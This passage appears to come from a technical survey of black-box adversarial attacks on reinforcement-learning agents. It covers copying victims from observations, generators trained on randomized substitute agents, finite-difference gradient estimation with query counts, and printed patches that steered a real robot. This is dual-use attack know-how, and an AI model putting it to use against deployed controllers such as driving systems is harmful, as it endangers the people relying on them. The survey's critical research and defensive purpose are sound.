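None of these scores would be evidence of transfer if any disturbance of the same size hurt the victim just as much. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* after testing it on their own attack. Their attacker also has no access to the environment or the victim's training method. It records 500 episodes and trains a sequence-to-sequence model to predict the victim's next action, or its next ten, from its recent observations, its recent actions and the current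 observation.

The victims played Space Invaders, Pong and CartPole, a simple task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The models predicted the actions of DQN agents well:

| Game | Accuracy for the next action | Accuracy for the next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

Zhao and colleagues then attacked these models with FGSM and with PGD, a multi-step version of FGSM, and added the resulting perturbations to the victim's current observation. They compared the effect with that of Gaussian noise of the same L2 length, repeating each test 20 times. The perturbations transferred in CartPole, where they changed the victim's action more often than noise did, whether the victim was trained with DQN, A2C or Rainbow (an extended version of DQN). But they did not lower the victim's score significantly more than noise did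 in any of the games.

Changing an agent's action often doesn't lower its score. A Pong player, for example, can move the wrong way while the ball is travelling toward its opponent and still get back in time. An attack that changes more actions than noise does will therefore lower the score more only if enough of the changes come when the choice of action affects the score. Zhao and colleagues concluded that earlier work had a "serious methodological deficiency" because it lacked a comparison with noise.

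The size of the perturbation needed to ruin an agent's performance also varied greatly between games. An L2 length of 0.8 was enough in Pong, while Space Invaders required at least 4.0. Spread evenly over one 84 × 84-pixel frame, perturbations of these sizes change each pixel by about 2 and 12 grey levels out of 255, respectively.

Inkawhich and colleagues also found that small amounts of uniform noise significantly lowered their agents' scores. They attribute this to the narrow range of images the agents learn from. Atari frames lack the varied lighting and visual clutter of photographs, so an agent may never have learned to ignore small changes to pixels. To make sure that their results came from transfer rather than from this sensitivity to noise, they trained their agents with random noise added to the frames and tested the proxies only on these agents. The agents coped better with noise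 and played about as well as before on clean frames, but perturbations from the proxies still ruined their scores.

This is a good reply to the objection for their own experiments. It may also explain why the two groups reached different conclusions, since a better attack can do little more damage to an agent that noise alone already cripples. But the attacks differed in other ways too, and neither group tested the other's method. Korkmaz's later comparison with Gaussian noise shows that noise alone sometimes does very little damage. How much of an attack's damage noise alone would cause depends on the agent and the budget, so each experiment needs its own noise baseline.

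### Copies from a few thousand observations

An attacker may have only a short time to watch a victim. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) copied CartPole agents from only 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observations, equivalent to between two and ten full 500-step episodes.

They used a published method called Deep Q-Learning from Demonstrations, which trains a Q-network on recordings of an expert before letting it practise. Part of its loss makes the network prefer the expert's action a_E by a margin:

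J_E = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E).

The margin l is zero for the expert's own action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the expert pushed the cart left, and the network scores left at 1.0 and right at 0.5. Left already scores higher, but the loss is max(1.0, 0.5 + 0.8) − 1.0 = 0.3, so training continues to separate the scores until they are at least 0.8 apart. Other parts of the loss make the scores consistent with the rewards that followed, one step and ten steps ahead. Without them, the network would learn which action to choose but not how much reward to expect from it.

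For every state in an episode, Behzadan and Hsu looked for an FGSM perturbation with a step size of 0.01 that changed the copy's action. If they found one, they showed it to the original agent and counted a success if that agent's action also changed. These are the average numbers of successes per 500-step episode, over 100 episodes:

| Victim's training algorithm | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
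|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

With 5,000 observations, the attacker could change about a third of the victim's actions. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the increase to more demonstrations bringing the copy's training data closer to the victim's. However, the counts combine how often FGSM fooled the copy with how often the perturbation then fooled the victim. The paper doesn't report how many perturbations fooled each copy, so some of the increase may come from copies that were easier to fool. It also doesn't compare the perturbations with noise.

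Unlike an eavesdropper, the attacker in this experiment has a replica of the environment. After initial training on recordings, the copy continued practising in the replica, for up to 100,000 training steps in total. CartPole is also far simpler than a video game, since each observation is four numbers. FGSM can move them in only 16 combinations of up and down, so a copy could easily get every sign right by luck. With 28,224 inputs, that is practically impossible, although the attack doesn't need every sign to be right.

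In another experiment, Behzadan and Hsu trained an attacker to decide when to interfere, using the copy's scores to pick the worst action. The victims lost between 478 and 491 points out of 500, and the attacker needed 6 to 11 perturbations per episode. The experiment assumed that every perturbation makes the victim take the intended action, so it shows that a copy can identify harmful actions, but not whether an attacker could cause them without the victim's gradients. The perturbations were also frequent for such short episodes, most of which ended within about 14 steps.

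The researchers suggest that an agent could defend against this by sometimes choosing at random among actions that are almost as good as the one it ranks highest, which would make its behaviour harder to copy. They did not test this defence, and it would somewhat reduce the agent's performance.

### Copying the scores as well as the choices

An action reveals only which score was highest. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* assumes an attacker who can query the victim and read all its Q-values, and uses them to train a copy in an attack it labels obs-imi-bb. A softmax turns the victim's scores for a state into probabilities pₐ and the copy's scores into probabilities qₐ. Training then minimises the difference between them, summed over the recorded states:

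L = Σₛ Σₐ pₐ ln(pₐ / qₐ).

The attacker divides the victim's scores by a constant τ, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. For scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, τ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the copy also learns that the second action scored higher than the third. With τ = 0.1, the first action has a probability above 0.9999, and the copy learns little beyond which action the victim chose.

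The differences between the scores show an attacker how close the victim is to switching actions. If the scores are 2, 1.9 and 0.5, a slight push is enough to make the victim take the second action, but if they are 2, −5 and 0.5, it takes a much larger one. A recording of the victim's actions would be the same in both cases.

The paper tested the attack in five environments. The L∞ budgets were 0.005 and 0.01 for two Atari games and two simulated robots, and 0.05 and 0.1 for the driving simulator TORCS. The TORCS victim was a DQN agent with nine actions, such as turning left while braking, and it earned a reward of 1,720.8 per episode without perturbations. The paper reports that in TORCS, perturbations from copies reduced the reward more than those from independently trained surrogates did, whether or not the copy had the victim's architecture. However, the "different" architecture added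 only one layer of 128 units.

The TORCS rewards under attack appear only in graphs, so the ranking is better supported than any exact margin. One random noise pattern, added to every frame at the same budgets, was not effective. This also favours transfer, but the check is partial, because a new random pattern for each frame would have been a closer comparison.

An imitator has an advantage over an independent surrogate because it learns which actions this particular victim prefers. In Inkawhich and colleagues' Atari experiments, however, the imitator only matched the surrogate. The imitator saw actions without scores, and its architecture differed from the victim's, while the surrogate's was the same. Either difference could explain the result.

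### Whether matching actions means matching gradients

A copy can agree with its victim on every recorded action and still have a gradient that is useless for attacking it. Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness in ordinary play because the ball covers both or neither. The victim moves left if pixel 1 is brighter than 0.5, and the copy moves left if pixel 2 is, so their actions match in every recording of ordinary play. Now suppose both pixels are at 0.6 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.2. The copy's gradient involves only pixel 2, so the attacker lowers pixel 2 to 0.4. This changes the copy's action, but the victim still moves left because pixel 1 is still at 0.6.

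Game screens contain a lot of repeated information. The four frames in an agent's input are nearly identical, and most of the background never changes. Perturbed screens never occur in the game, so the recorded actions don't show how the victim responds to them.

Ordinary training makes the extreme case in this example unlikely. If a simple linear model starts with equal weights on the two pixels, gradient descent keeps the weights equal, because the pixels always have the same value. A copy and a victim trained in similar ways may therefore spread their weights over duplicates similarly and end up with similar gradients, though the recordings don't guarantee this.

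The experiments also suggest that a surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its perturbations work. Zhao and colleagues' models predicted 97% of a Pong agent's actions, yet their perturbations lowered the agent's score only slightly more than noise did. These models took the victim's past actions as an input, and the attack used only the gradient for the current observation. An agent that tends to repeat its moves is easy to predict from its past actions alone, so a model could be highly accurate while making little use of the pixels the attacker wants to change. Perturbations from the psychic and the assessor, which don't predict actions, still harmed hardened agents.

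None of these papers directly measures how well the surrogate's gradients match the victim's. Inkawhich and colleagues compared saliency maps, which show which areas of the screen most affect a network's output. In Seaquest, the ordinary surrogate's map was very similar to the victim's, and the imitator's came closest among the proxies. The assessor's output depended less on the victim's submarine and more on the objects around it that could bring rewards. But the maps were compared by eye, and two networks may rely on the same area yet respond in opposite ways to a brighter pixel there. The researchers had the victims' weights, so they could have calculated the agreement between gradients frame by frame, as Papernot and colleagues did for digit classifiers.

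### Drift and chosen actions

A copy also becomes less reliable as an attack goes on. Zhao and colleagues found that their attacks weakened over time, and suspect that errors build up as they do in imitation learning, because the victim reaches states that are missing from the recordings. Recordings of only competent play don't show how the victim tries to recover from trouble.

The same gap makes it harder to force a particular action. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker who has never seen the victim take a bad action is unlikely to know which bad action to aim for. The psychic and the assessor don't output actions, so an attacker could not use either alone to select one. An attacker can run FGSM on an imitator to target a chosen action, but Inkawhich and colleagues measured only lost reward.

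Zhao and colleagues did try to control when the victim would misbehave. In what they call a time-bomb attack, the attacker perturbs a single observation to change the victim's action several steps later. They computed perturbations on copies of DQN agents and applied them to A2C and Rainbow agents. The attack worked better on A2C than on Rainbow, and better in Space Invaders than in Pong. With budgets above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded more than 70% of the time against every agent.

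At that budget, the attacker can turn a black pixel almost white. The attack also counts as a success if the victim's later action changes to any other action. One early disturbance can change the course of a game, after which later actions are likely to differ anyway. Changing an action at a chosen moment in this way is far easier than making the victim carry out a plan.

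## A generator trained on substitute agents and used on an unseen one

An attacker has to watch a victim to copy it, and needs the victim's environment to train an ordinary surrogate. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid both requirements in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*. Their attacker trains several substitute agents, fits one perturbation generator to all of them, and then uses the generator on an agent it has never seen or queried. This appears to be the closest published test of the question Tretschk and colleagues left open, although the attack only lowers the victim's score and does not aim for a chosen goal.

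The method borrows domain randomization from robotics. Engineers who train a robot in simulation often vary the simulated masses, textures or lighting so that the real world will resemble the conditions the robot was trained on. Pan and colleagues similarly vary the substitute agents used to train the generator, hoping that it will also work on the real victim.

### Training against many substitutes

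For a state s, the generator computes a list of numbers f(s) of the same length, and the victim receives

s̃ = s + ε · tanh(f(s)).

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, so no entry of the state changes by more than ε. Training looks for the generator that gives the lowest average return across all the substitutes. At each step:

1. The generator alters the current state, and a substitute chooses an action for the altered state.
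2. The simulator carries out the action from the true state and returns a reward and the next state, which the attacker stores.
3. The attacker draws a batch of stored steps, alters their states with the current generator and reverses the sign of every reward.
4. The attacker computes a loss and passes its derivatives back through the substitute's networks into the generator.

The generator's loss has two terms. The first is the substitute's own training loss with the reward r replaced by −r, which trains the generator to reduce the agent's long-term reward. The second is the average of V(s̃), the return that the substitute's value network predicts from the altered states. Minimising this second term steers the generator toward states with low predicted returns.

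The generator still learns from gradients, but they all come from networks the attacker trained. The substitutes' gradients replace the victim's in the chain rule behind the 2018 attack, so the experiment directly tests whether the attack transfers to the victim.

### Two robots and five kinds of variation

The victims control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They observe a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than an image. The four training algorithms are PPO, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), NAF (normalized advantage functions) and SAC (soft actor-critic). DDPG trains a policy network, called the actor, together with a critic that scores its actions. NAF adapts Q-learning to continuous actions, and SAC also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.

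| What varies | Number of settings | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 21 | The masses of the robot's parts |
| Reward | 5 | For HalfCheetah, the weight on speed and on the size of the actions; for Walker2d, a moving speed of 0, 1.5, 4, 8 or 10 |
| Action space | 5 | The number of outputs the agent has |
| Algorithm | 4 | DDPG, NAF, SAC or PPO |
| Network structure | 4, though the paper lists only three | 2, 3 or 4 layers |

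Covering all the combinations would take 8,400 agents per robot, so Pan and colleagues varied one aspect at a time. They then attacked a victim trained under a setting they had left out of the generator's training.

They describe an attacker with "almost no knowledge" of the victim's training environment, but in each of these tests the attacker knows much more than that. In the dynamics test, the substitutes share the victim's algorithm, network, reward and type of robot, and only the masses differ. The victim's masses also come from the same kind of random variation as the substitutes'.

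The action-space test is also easier than it sounds. If an agent has too few outputs, the simulator fills in zeros for the rest, so one or two joints receive no command. If it has too many, the simulator ignores the extras. The agent is then still controlling the ordinary robot, so the test changes little for a generator that only alters observations.

### The attacks used for comparison

Two of the rival attacks, FGSM and PGD, use the victim's weights to compute a new perturbation for every state. A third is a generator from the 2019 version of *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which labels it obs-nn-wb. It has the same tanh limit, and for a DQN victim its loss is essentially the one Tretschk and colleagues used, with the attacker's reward set to the negative of the victim's. In the driving simulator TORCS, the 2019 generator did more damage than FGSM with the same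 access to the weights and caused many more collisions.

The remaining rival is a generator trained on substitutes without randomization, which shows how much the variety adds.

Pan and colleagues describe the two generator baselines inconsistently. In their list of baselines, the "white-box" generator trains on other agents with default settings and then transfers, while the transfer generator trains on agents with the victim's settings. The first of these would not be a white-box attack. In their discussion of the results, the white-box generator shares the victim's settings and the transfer generator does not. The supplement matches this second version and adds that the white-box generator trains on the victim itself. The list probably swaps the two labels, but the inconsistency leaves some doubt about any claim to have beaten the white-box generator.

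### Where transfer held and where it weakened

| How the victim differs from the substitutes | Result of training on varied substitutes |
|---|---|
| Dynamics, network structure or action space | As much damage as plain transfer, or more, on both robots |
| Reward | Weaker, and sometimes worse than plain transfer |
| Algorithm | No reliable gain, since generators trained on one algorithm often transferred already |
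| All five at once | Close to the white-box attacks in the main results, but no consistent gain in the supplement |

The weaker result for rewards fits Huang and colleagues' 2017 claim about transfer, which required both policies to have learned to solve the same task. Pan and colleagues add that different rewards can conflict. For example, one Walker2d substitute might earn reward for standing still and another for moving at a speed of 10. A perturbation that makes both robots stop ruins the second agent's score but helps the first. The generator has to produce a perturbation that hurts both, such as one that makes them fall.

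Conflict alone doesn't explain the pattern, however. When the reward was unknown, the attack still had some success on Walker2d, where one would expect more trouble than on HalfCheetah. The Walker2d rewards range from standing still to running, while the HalfCheetah rewards all combine speed with the size of the actions. A walking robot may have an obvious weakness, since falling over lowers the reward at almost any target speed, but the paper does not test this.

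Pan and colleagues seem optimistic in concluding that keeping the reward function secret would be an effective defence. Anyone who watches a delivery robot briefly can guess roughly what its designers reward, and the attacker's substitute agents don't need exactly the same reward function.

To test transfer between algorithms, the researchers trained generators on DDPG, NAF or SAC agents and on all three together, then attacked victims of each kind with ε at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. They call this transfer "already strong" in one passage and "not very stable" in another, which probably means it varied a lot between pairs of algorithms.

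The test that randomized everything would be the most realistic, but it is the hardest to interpret. Pan and colleagues evaluated the generators in this test on victims that covered all the dynamics, networks, action spaces and rewards, and they do not report keeping any of these settings out of training. Good results could partly reflect victims that very closely resembled the substitutes.

Nearly all the results appear in graphs. Those in the supplement give the victim's reward as a percentage of its reward under PGD, because the raw rewards varied so much between settings. These percentages don't show how much reward the victim lost overall. If PGD cuts a reward of 5,000 to 1,000 and the generator cuts it to 800, the graph shows 80%. If PGD cuts it only to 4,000 and the generator to 3,200, the graph also shows 80%, although the victim still earns 64% of its original reward.

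### Why transfer sometimes beat the white-box attacks

In some tests, the randomized generator did more damage than attacks that used the victim's weights. Pan and colleagues suggest that varied training makes the attack more robust as well as more transferable, so it lowers the reward more steadily. Baluja and Fischer's experiments offer some support, since generators trained on three classifiers were more successful against unseen classifiers than generators trained on one. But this doesn't fully explain why the generator would outperform attacks made for the victim itself, and there are simpler explanations.

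FGSM and PGD were weak baselines here. As Pan and colleagues set them up, they lower the victim's value estimate for one state at a time. In DDPG, that estimate comes from the critic, while a separate network, the actor, chooses the actions. A perturbation can therefore greatly lower the critic's estimate without much changing what the robot does. Neither attack considers later states, whereas the generator trains on rewards over time. A generator had already beaten FGSM in TORCS in 2019 without any randomization.

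*SEBA* (2025) also shows that an attacker who has the weights can do much more damage with one objective than with another. Huang and colleagues attacked agents that control simulated robots from images. On a running task with a normal score of 859, a white-box attack guided by the critic cut the score to 118, while one that pushed the victim's action as far as possible from its usual choice cut it to 29. An attack that beats one white-box attack may therefore still be weaker than the best one.

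The white-box generator is a fairer comparison, since it also trains on long-term reward. If it did worse too, randomization might be the reason, but its training might also have settled on a mediocre attack. A result in the supplement to Pan and colleagues' paper points to the second possibility. On HalfCheetah with ε = 0.2 and no randomization, a generator trained only on SAC agents did more damage to DDPG victims than one trained on DDPG agents. Pan and colleagues suspect that SAC explores more widely during training and so exposes the attacker to more of the states where an agent is weak.

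*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar result. The attacker controls a simulated person whom a robot can see and does not alter the robot's observations directly. Each adversary trained with a single victim, but one of them harmed a different robot more than that robot's own adversary did, averaged over 30 runs. Training on the actual victim evidently does not guarantee finding its worst weakness, with or without randomization.

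A direct test of the robustness explanation would compare three generators with equal amounts of training: one trained on the victim alone, one on varied substitutes, and one on the victim and the substitutes together. If variety itself makes an attack stronger, the generator trained on both should beat the one trained on the victim alone. Training each generator several times would also show how often one turns out badly by chance. Pan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

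### Small inputs and an untargeted attack

This short workshop paper covers two robots, and its victims have very small inputs. In the linear model of FGSM, the best perturbation's advantage over random noise falls from a factor of 168 for a stack of Atari frames to about 4.5 for a state of 20 numbers. Random noise is therefore a much stronger baseline on these robots than on a game screen, but the paper does not include it. Comparison with the plain transfer generator shows what randomization adds, but not how much of the damage any disturbance would have caused.

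The perturbations could also be large. If the joint angles are in radians, as is usual in MuJoCo, ε = 0.2 lets the attacker misreport every angle by up to 11 degrees, and ε = 0.6 by up to 34 degrees. The same ε may be a small error in a joint's speed, so the relative size of the perturbation can vary widely across the parts of the state.

The training procedure could also be used for goals other than lowering scores. An attacker could replace −r with an adversarial reward for the chosen goal and drop the part of the loss that makes states look bad. This would be the 2018 attack, trained on many substitutes instead of the victim. The substitutes' own rewards could no longer conflict as objectives, because the attacker would score all of them by the same adversarial reward. But agents trained for different tasks might still react differently to the same perturbation, and a targeted attack can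 tolerate much less of this variation than one that only lowers scores.

### Later generators and the missing image test

There appears to be no published experiment in which a generator trained on substitute agents steered an unseen agent toward a chosen goal, or in which even an untargeted generator was tested this way on image inputs. Later work has produced generators for image inputs and generators that target chosen actions, but they learn from the victim they attack.

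In *PGN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained generators against DQN agents in four Atari games. Their targeted version makes the agent choose the action it normally rates lowest. As in Baluja and Fischer's method, the training target keeps the other actions in their original order, and it raises the worst action's score to ten times the highest score. The attack needs the victim's network, so its results do not measure transfer. It also targets the worst action in each frame separately, without planning a sequence of actions. The targeted generator in *SEBA* does not need the victim's weights, but training it took 800,000 queries to the victim.

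Experiments with ordinary perturbations suggest that the image test could go either way. Yu and Sun, in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), attacked A3C agents with six standard methods, first using the victim's weights and then using substitutes with different network architectures. These are the victims' average scores over ten trials, across all the methods and settings:

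| Game | No attack | Perturbations made with the victim's weights | Perturbations made on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.8 | 3.5 to 76.1 | 44.4 to 142.4 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 250 to 1,530 | 1,890 to 2,930 |
| Pong | 20.6 | −22.0 to −11.4 | 19.5 to 20.9 |

(The −22.0 must be an error, because a Pong score cannot fall below −21.)

Perturbations from a substitute removed most of the victim's score in Breakout but had almost no effect in Pong, even though the same methods made the Pong agent lose badly when they used its own weights. Huang and colleagues (2017) and Korkmaz both found transfer in Pong. The size of the perturbations may explain the difference. The largest FGSM budget in Pong was 0.003, less than one grey level out of 255, and the 2017 results showed stronger transfer at larger budgets.

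After transfer failed, Yu and Sun trained a generator on the victim's reactions instead, which lowered the Pong score to −12.07. They did not try fitting a generator to several substitutes. Tretschk and colleagues used much larger perturbations to steer Pong agents in 2018, so the failure at 0.003 is weak evidence about whether their generator would have transferred.

Other authors confirm the gap. According to *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), BIA, an attack that learns to steer agents toward behaviour the attacker has demonstrated, still needs the victim to take part in training. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains other agents in the scene to disrupt the victim, leaves transfer to victims trained with a different algorithm for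 future work.

Work on transfer to unseen agents has come further with fixed perturbations than with generators. In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), one perturbation made for a reinforcement-learning detector of network intrusions also weakened detectors with other architectures. *Beyond Crash* (2026) comes closer to an image attack with a chosen goal, since its attacker wants to hijack a self-driving car rather than just crash it. Patches made on one driving model scored 100% on one of the paper's two success measures against a differently built model, and on the other measure they did about as well as when the attacker knew the weights. But the two models were closely related, since both processed images with the same type of network, ResNet-34, and the attack scenario was a car whose software had been updated. A patch also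 stays the same throughout the drive, while a transferred generator would have to choose the right perturbation for each new frame.

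## Estimating the victim's gradient from queries

To train their generator, Tretschk and colleagues needed to know how the victim's scores change with each number in its input. An attacker can only guess these slopes from a surrogate but can measure them by querying the victim. In the earlier one-pixel example, the victim's score was 1.65 for an input of 0.55. Two more queries are enough to find the slope there. If the score is 1.68 at 0.56 and 1.62 at 0.54, the slope is (1.68 − 1.62)/0.02, or 3.

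This is the method of finite differences. For an input s with d numbers and a loss L, it estimates each entry of the gradient as

∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ [L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s − δeᵢ)] / 2δ,

where eᵢ is 1 for input i and 0 for all the others, and δ is a small step. The method needs 2d queries and no surrogate.

The 2022 version of *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* applied finite differences to trained agents. Its motivating scenario is a company that ships an executable copy of its agent to customers or offers the agent as an online service. For each frame, the attacker reads the victim's Q-values and targets the action with the lowest value. The attacker then changes the frame within an L∞ budget to lower the loss −log π(target | s), where π is obtained by converting the Q-values into probabilities. For robots with continuous actions, the loss is the squared distance between the victim's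 action and the target action.

At two queries per pixel, an 84 × 84 image with 7,056 pixels takes 14,112 queries. That figure may be too low for the paper's main test, where the victim reads 12 channels at each pixel position, or 84,672 numbers. Measuring each number separately would take 169,344 queries. The paper does not explain how one pair of queries covers all 12 channels.

### Looking only where the gradient is large

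Most pixels in a frame barely affect the agent's choice, and those that do tend to lie close together. The researchers used this pattern to save queries:

1. Pick some pixels at random and measure their slopes.
2. Keep the pixels whose slope is at least a threshold θ.
3. Measure the neighbours of those pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

One theorem establishes that the adaptive method finds large slopes more efficiently than random sampling if large slopes cluster enough. If 10% of all pixels have a large slope, random sampling finds one in 10% of its attempts. The adaptive method does better if the neighbour of a large-slope pixel also has a large slope more than 10% of the time. A second theorem gives an upper limit on the total error of the estimate, but it assumes that the search has found every large slope, which the method does not guarantee.

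Ten rounds took about 1,200 queries per frame, and 100 rounds took about 6,000. But ten rounds measure only about 9% of the pixels. The attacker has no gradient estimate for the rest, so an FGSM step leaves them unchanged.

### Weights, surrogates and queries compared

The main test used a DQN agent in the TORCS driving simulator. These are the agent's rewards over the first 500 frames:

| Attack | Queries per frame | Reward at ε = 0.05 | Reward at ε = 0.10 |
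|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 571.4 | 571.4 |
| FGSM with the victim's gradient | 0 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| FGSM on a surrogate (transfer) | 0 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Finite differences, all pixels | 14,112 | 11.9 | 14.9 |
| Adaptive sampling, 40 rounds | About 3,500 | 43.2 | 18.9 |
| Adaptive sampling, 20 rounds | About 2,000 | 89.8 | 23.6 |
| Adaptive sampling, 10 rounds | About 1,200 | 220.6 | 22.3 |

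At the smaller budget, finite differences came closer than transfer did to the attack that used the victim's weights. But transfer removed 92% of the reward without any queries, and adaptive sampling needed about 3,500 queries per frame to match it. At the larger budget, the gap between transfer and full finite differences nearly disappeared. The paper gives no margins of error for these rewards, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

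The attacker trained the surrogate in the victim's own environment with the victim's algorithm, which favours transfer. However, the 2022 comparison omits the imitation attack from the paper's 2019 version, which had done more damage in TORCS than independent surrogates. The comparison therefore does not show how well or how badly transfer attacks can perform at the extremes.

### One perturbation for the whole drive

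Attacking all 500 frames with full finite differences would take about 7 million queries, and the paper rates this attack as too slow to run in real time. The researchers therefore tried using one perturbation many times. They averaged the gradient over the first few frames, computed a single perturbation from the average, and added it to every later frame. In some versions they used only a fifth of the early frames, choosing those in which the Q-values of the different actions varied most or least. The query totals below are calculated from the cost per frame and do not appear in the paper:

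| Source of the perturbation | Total queries | Reward at ε = 0.05 | Reward at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, added after frame 10 | 0 | 581.74 | 583.59 |
| Victim's gradient, first 10 frames | 0 | 8.57 | 8.58 |
| Finite differences, first 10 frames | 141,120 | 9.40 | 8.47 |
| Finite differences, 2 of the first 10 with the most varied Q-values | 28,224 | 400.82 | 386.61 |
| Finite differences, first 60 frames | 846,720 | 27.41 | 24.60 |
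| Finite differences, 12 of the first 60 with the most varied Q-values | 169,344 | 30.27 | 22.62 |
| Finite differences, 12 of the first 60 with the least varied Q-values | 169,344 | 302.52 | 271.73 |
| 100 rounds of adaptive sampling, 12 of the first 60 with the most varied Q-values | About 72,000 | 28.7 | 28.2 |

Reusing the perturbation from the first 10 frames did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Korkmaz similarly found that in Atari games a fixed direction often did more damage than fresh perturbations. Noise did no harm here, so the damage must come from the perturbation's direction. Rewards were higher when the attacker waited 60 frames, probably in part because the car drove undisturbed during that time.

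Choosing the right frames made a large difference. When the Q-values are nearly equal, every action is about equally good, so a gradient measured there is a poor guide to causing a crash. The paper also offers a proof that attacking a frame with more varied Q-values always lowers the expected return at least as much as attacking one with less varied Q-values. But the proof relies on added assumptions about the range of the Q-values and how far apart the two frames are, so the result does not hold for every pair. The driving results support this rule for choosing frames better than the theorem does.

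### Games, simulated robots and a real one

The researchers also attacked DQN agents in two Atari games, Pong and the racing game Enduro, and DDPG agents that control two simulated robots. The attacker computed the reused perturbation from 12 selected frames with 100 rounds of adaptive sampling:

| Environment | ε | Transfer | Finite differences | One reused perturbation | Victim's gradient | No attack |
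|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 or 0.01 | −14.0 | −13.0 | −9.0 | −14.0 | 6.0 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 43.0 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 43.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 2,149.7 | 6,173.8 | 8,263.6 | 3,447.6 | 8,257.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 1,021.5 | 1,273.6 | 1,498.4 | 980.1 | 8,257.1 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 1,736.8 | 1,731.2 | 1,843.5 | 1,703.0 | 3,061.4 |
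| Hopper | 0.01 | 1,694.4 | 1,711.3 | 1,718.8 | 1,687.2 | 3,061.4 |

Transfer did about as well as finite differences in Pong and Hopper, slightly worse in Enduro, and far better in HalfCheetah at the smaller budget. Poor gradient estimates are unlikely to explain the HalfCheetah result, because the Hopper and HalfCheetah robots observe only about 20 numbers, and about 40 queries are enough to estimate the slope for each one. The attacks also had different aims. The finite-difference attack pushed the robot toward one bad action, which may have been a poor choice of target. The 2022 results for these four environments include no comparison with noise, and this omission matters most for the robots because they have so few inputs.

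The last test used a real Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera. A DQN agent drove it around a closed playground, choosing between going forward, turning left and turning right. The attacker printed a patch and placed it in the robot's view, so it didn't need to alter the camera feed. To make the patch work despite imperfect printing and placement, the researchers optimised it over many random positions, rotations, and changes of brightness and contrast. They then tested it from 50 viewing angles:

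| Position of the patch | Made with the victim's gradient | Made with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

The figures show how often the attack produced a chosen bad action, such as one that leads to a collision. Queries worked nearly as well as access to the weights when the patch was in front. But the robot had only three actions, and the paper does not report how often an ordinary printed picture would have changed its choice.

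### What the victim has to reveal

Finite differences need numerical outputs. Suppose the victim's Q-values are 2, 1.9 and 0.5, and a slightly brighter pixel raises the second to 1.901. An attacker who reads the scores can measure this change. One who sees only the chosen action gets the first action both times, so the estimated slope is zero. The same happens for almost every pixel in almost every frame. (The paper's formula for DQN probabilities contains an extra step that would return only the chosen action. This must be a slip, because the attack could not work that way.)

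Rounding can hide the slope too. If the victim reports its scores to two decimal places, a change of 0.001 will usually disappear. The attacker can take a larger step δ, but the error of the slope estimate grows roughly with δ².

Some attacks use only the chosen answer. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) calls them decision-based, in contrast to score-based attacks. A typical decision-based attack first finds an input on the boundary between two answers, where even a small random change can switch the answer. Averaging the changes that switch it gives an approximate direction. The attacker takes a step in that direction, finds the boundary again and repeats. Schott and colleagues list several ways to reduce the number of queries, but still describe these methods as generally needing many. Against a moving agent, the attacker would have to finish this search before each new action or find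 a perturbation it could reuse.

### Changing a few pixels in a few frames

An attacker with access to scores can also search without estimating a gradient at all. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, changed between 1 and 10 pixels of an Atari frame and read the victim's action probabilities. If o is the action the victim originally preferred, they looked for the perturbation δ that maximises

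D = max π(j | s + δ) − π(o | s + δ), taken over all actions j other than o.

When D is positive, another action has become more probable than o and the attack has succeeded. For example, if the probabilities move from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, D rises from −0.5 to 0.05.

A genetic algorithm searches for a perturbation, starting with 10 candidates, each a list of pixel positions and new brightness values. It keeps the best 20%, combines and randomly alters candidates to make new ones, and repeats until D is positive or it has tried 400 candidates.

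Qu and colleagues attacked only frames in which the victim was confident, as measured by the normalised entropy of its action probabilities:

ζ = −Σ p(a) log p(a) / log m,

where m is the number of actions. The value is 1 if all actions are equally likely and close to 0 if one is almost certain. With three actions, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.1. In Pong, low values occurred when the ball was near the paddle, where a wrong move costs a point.

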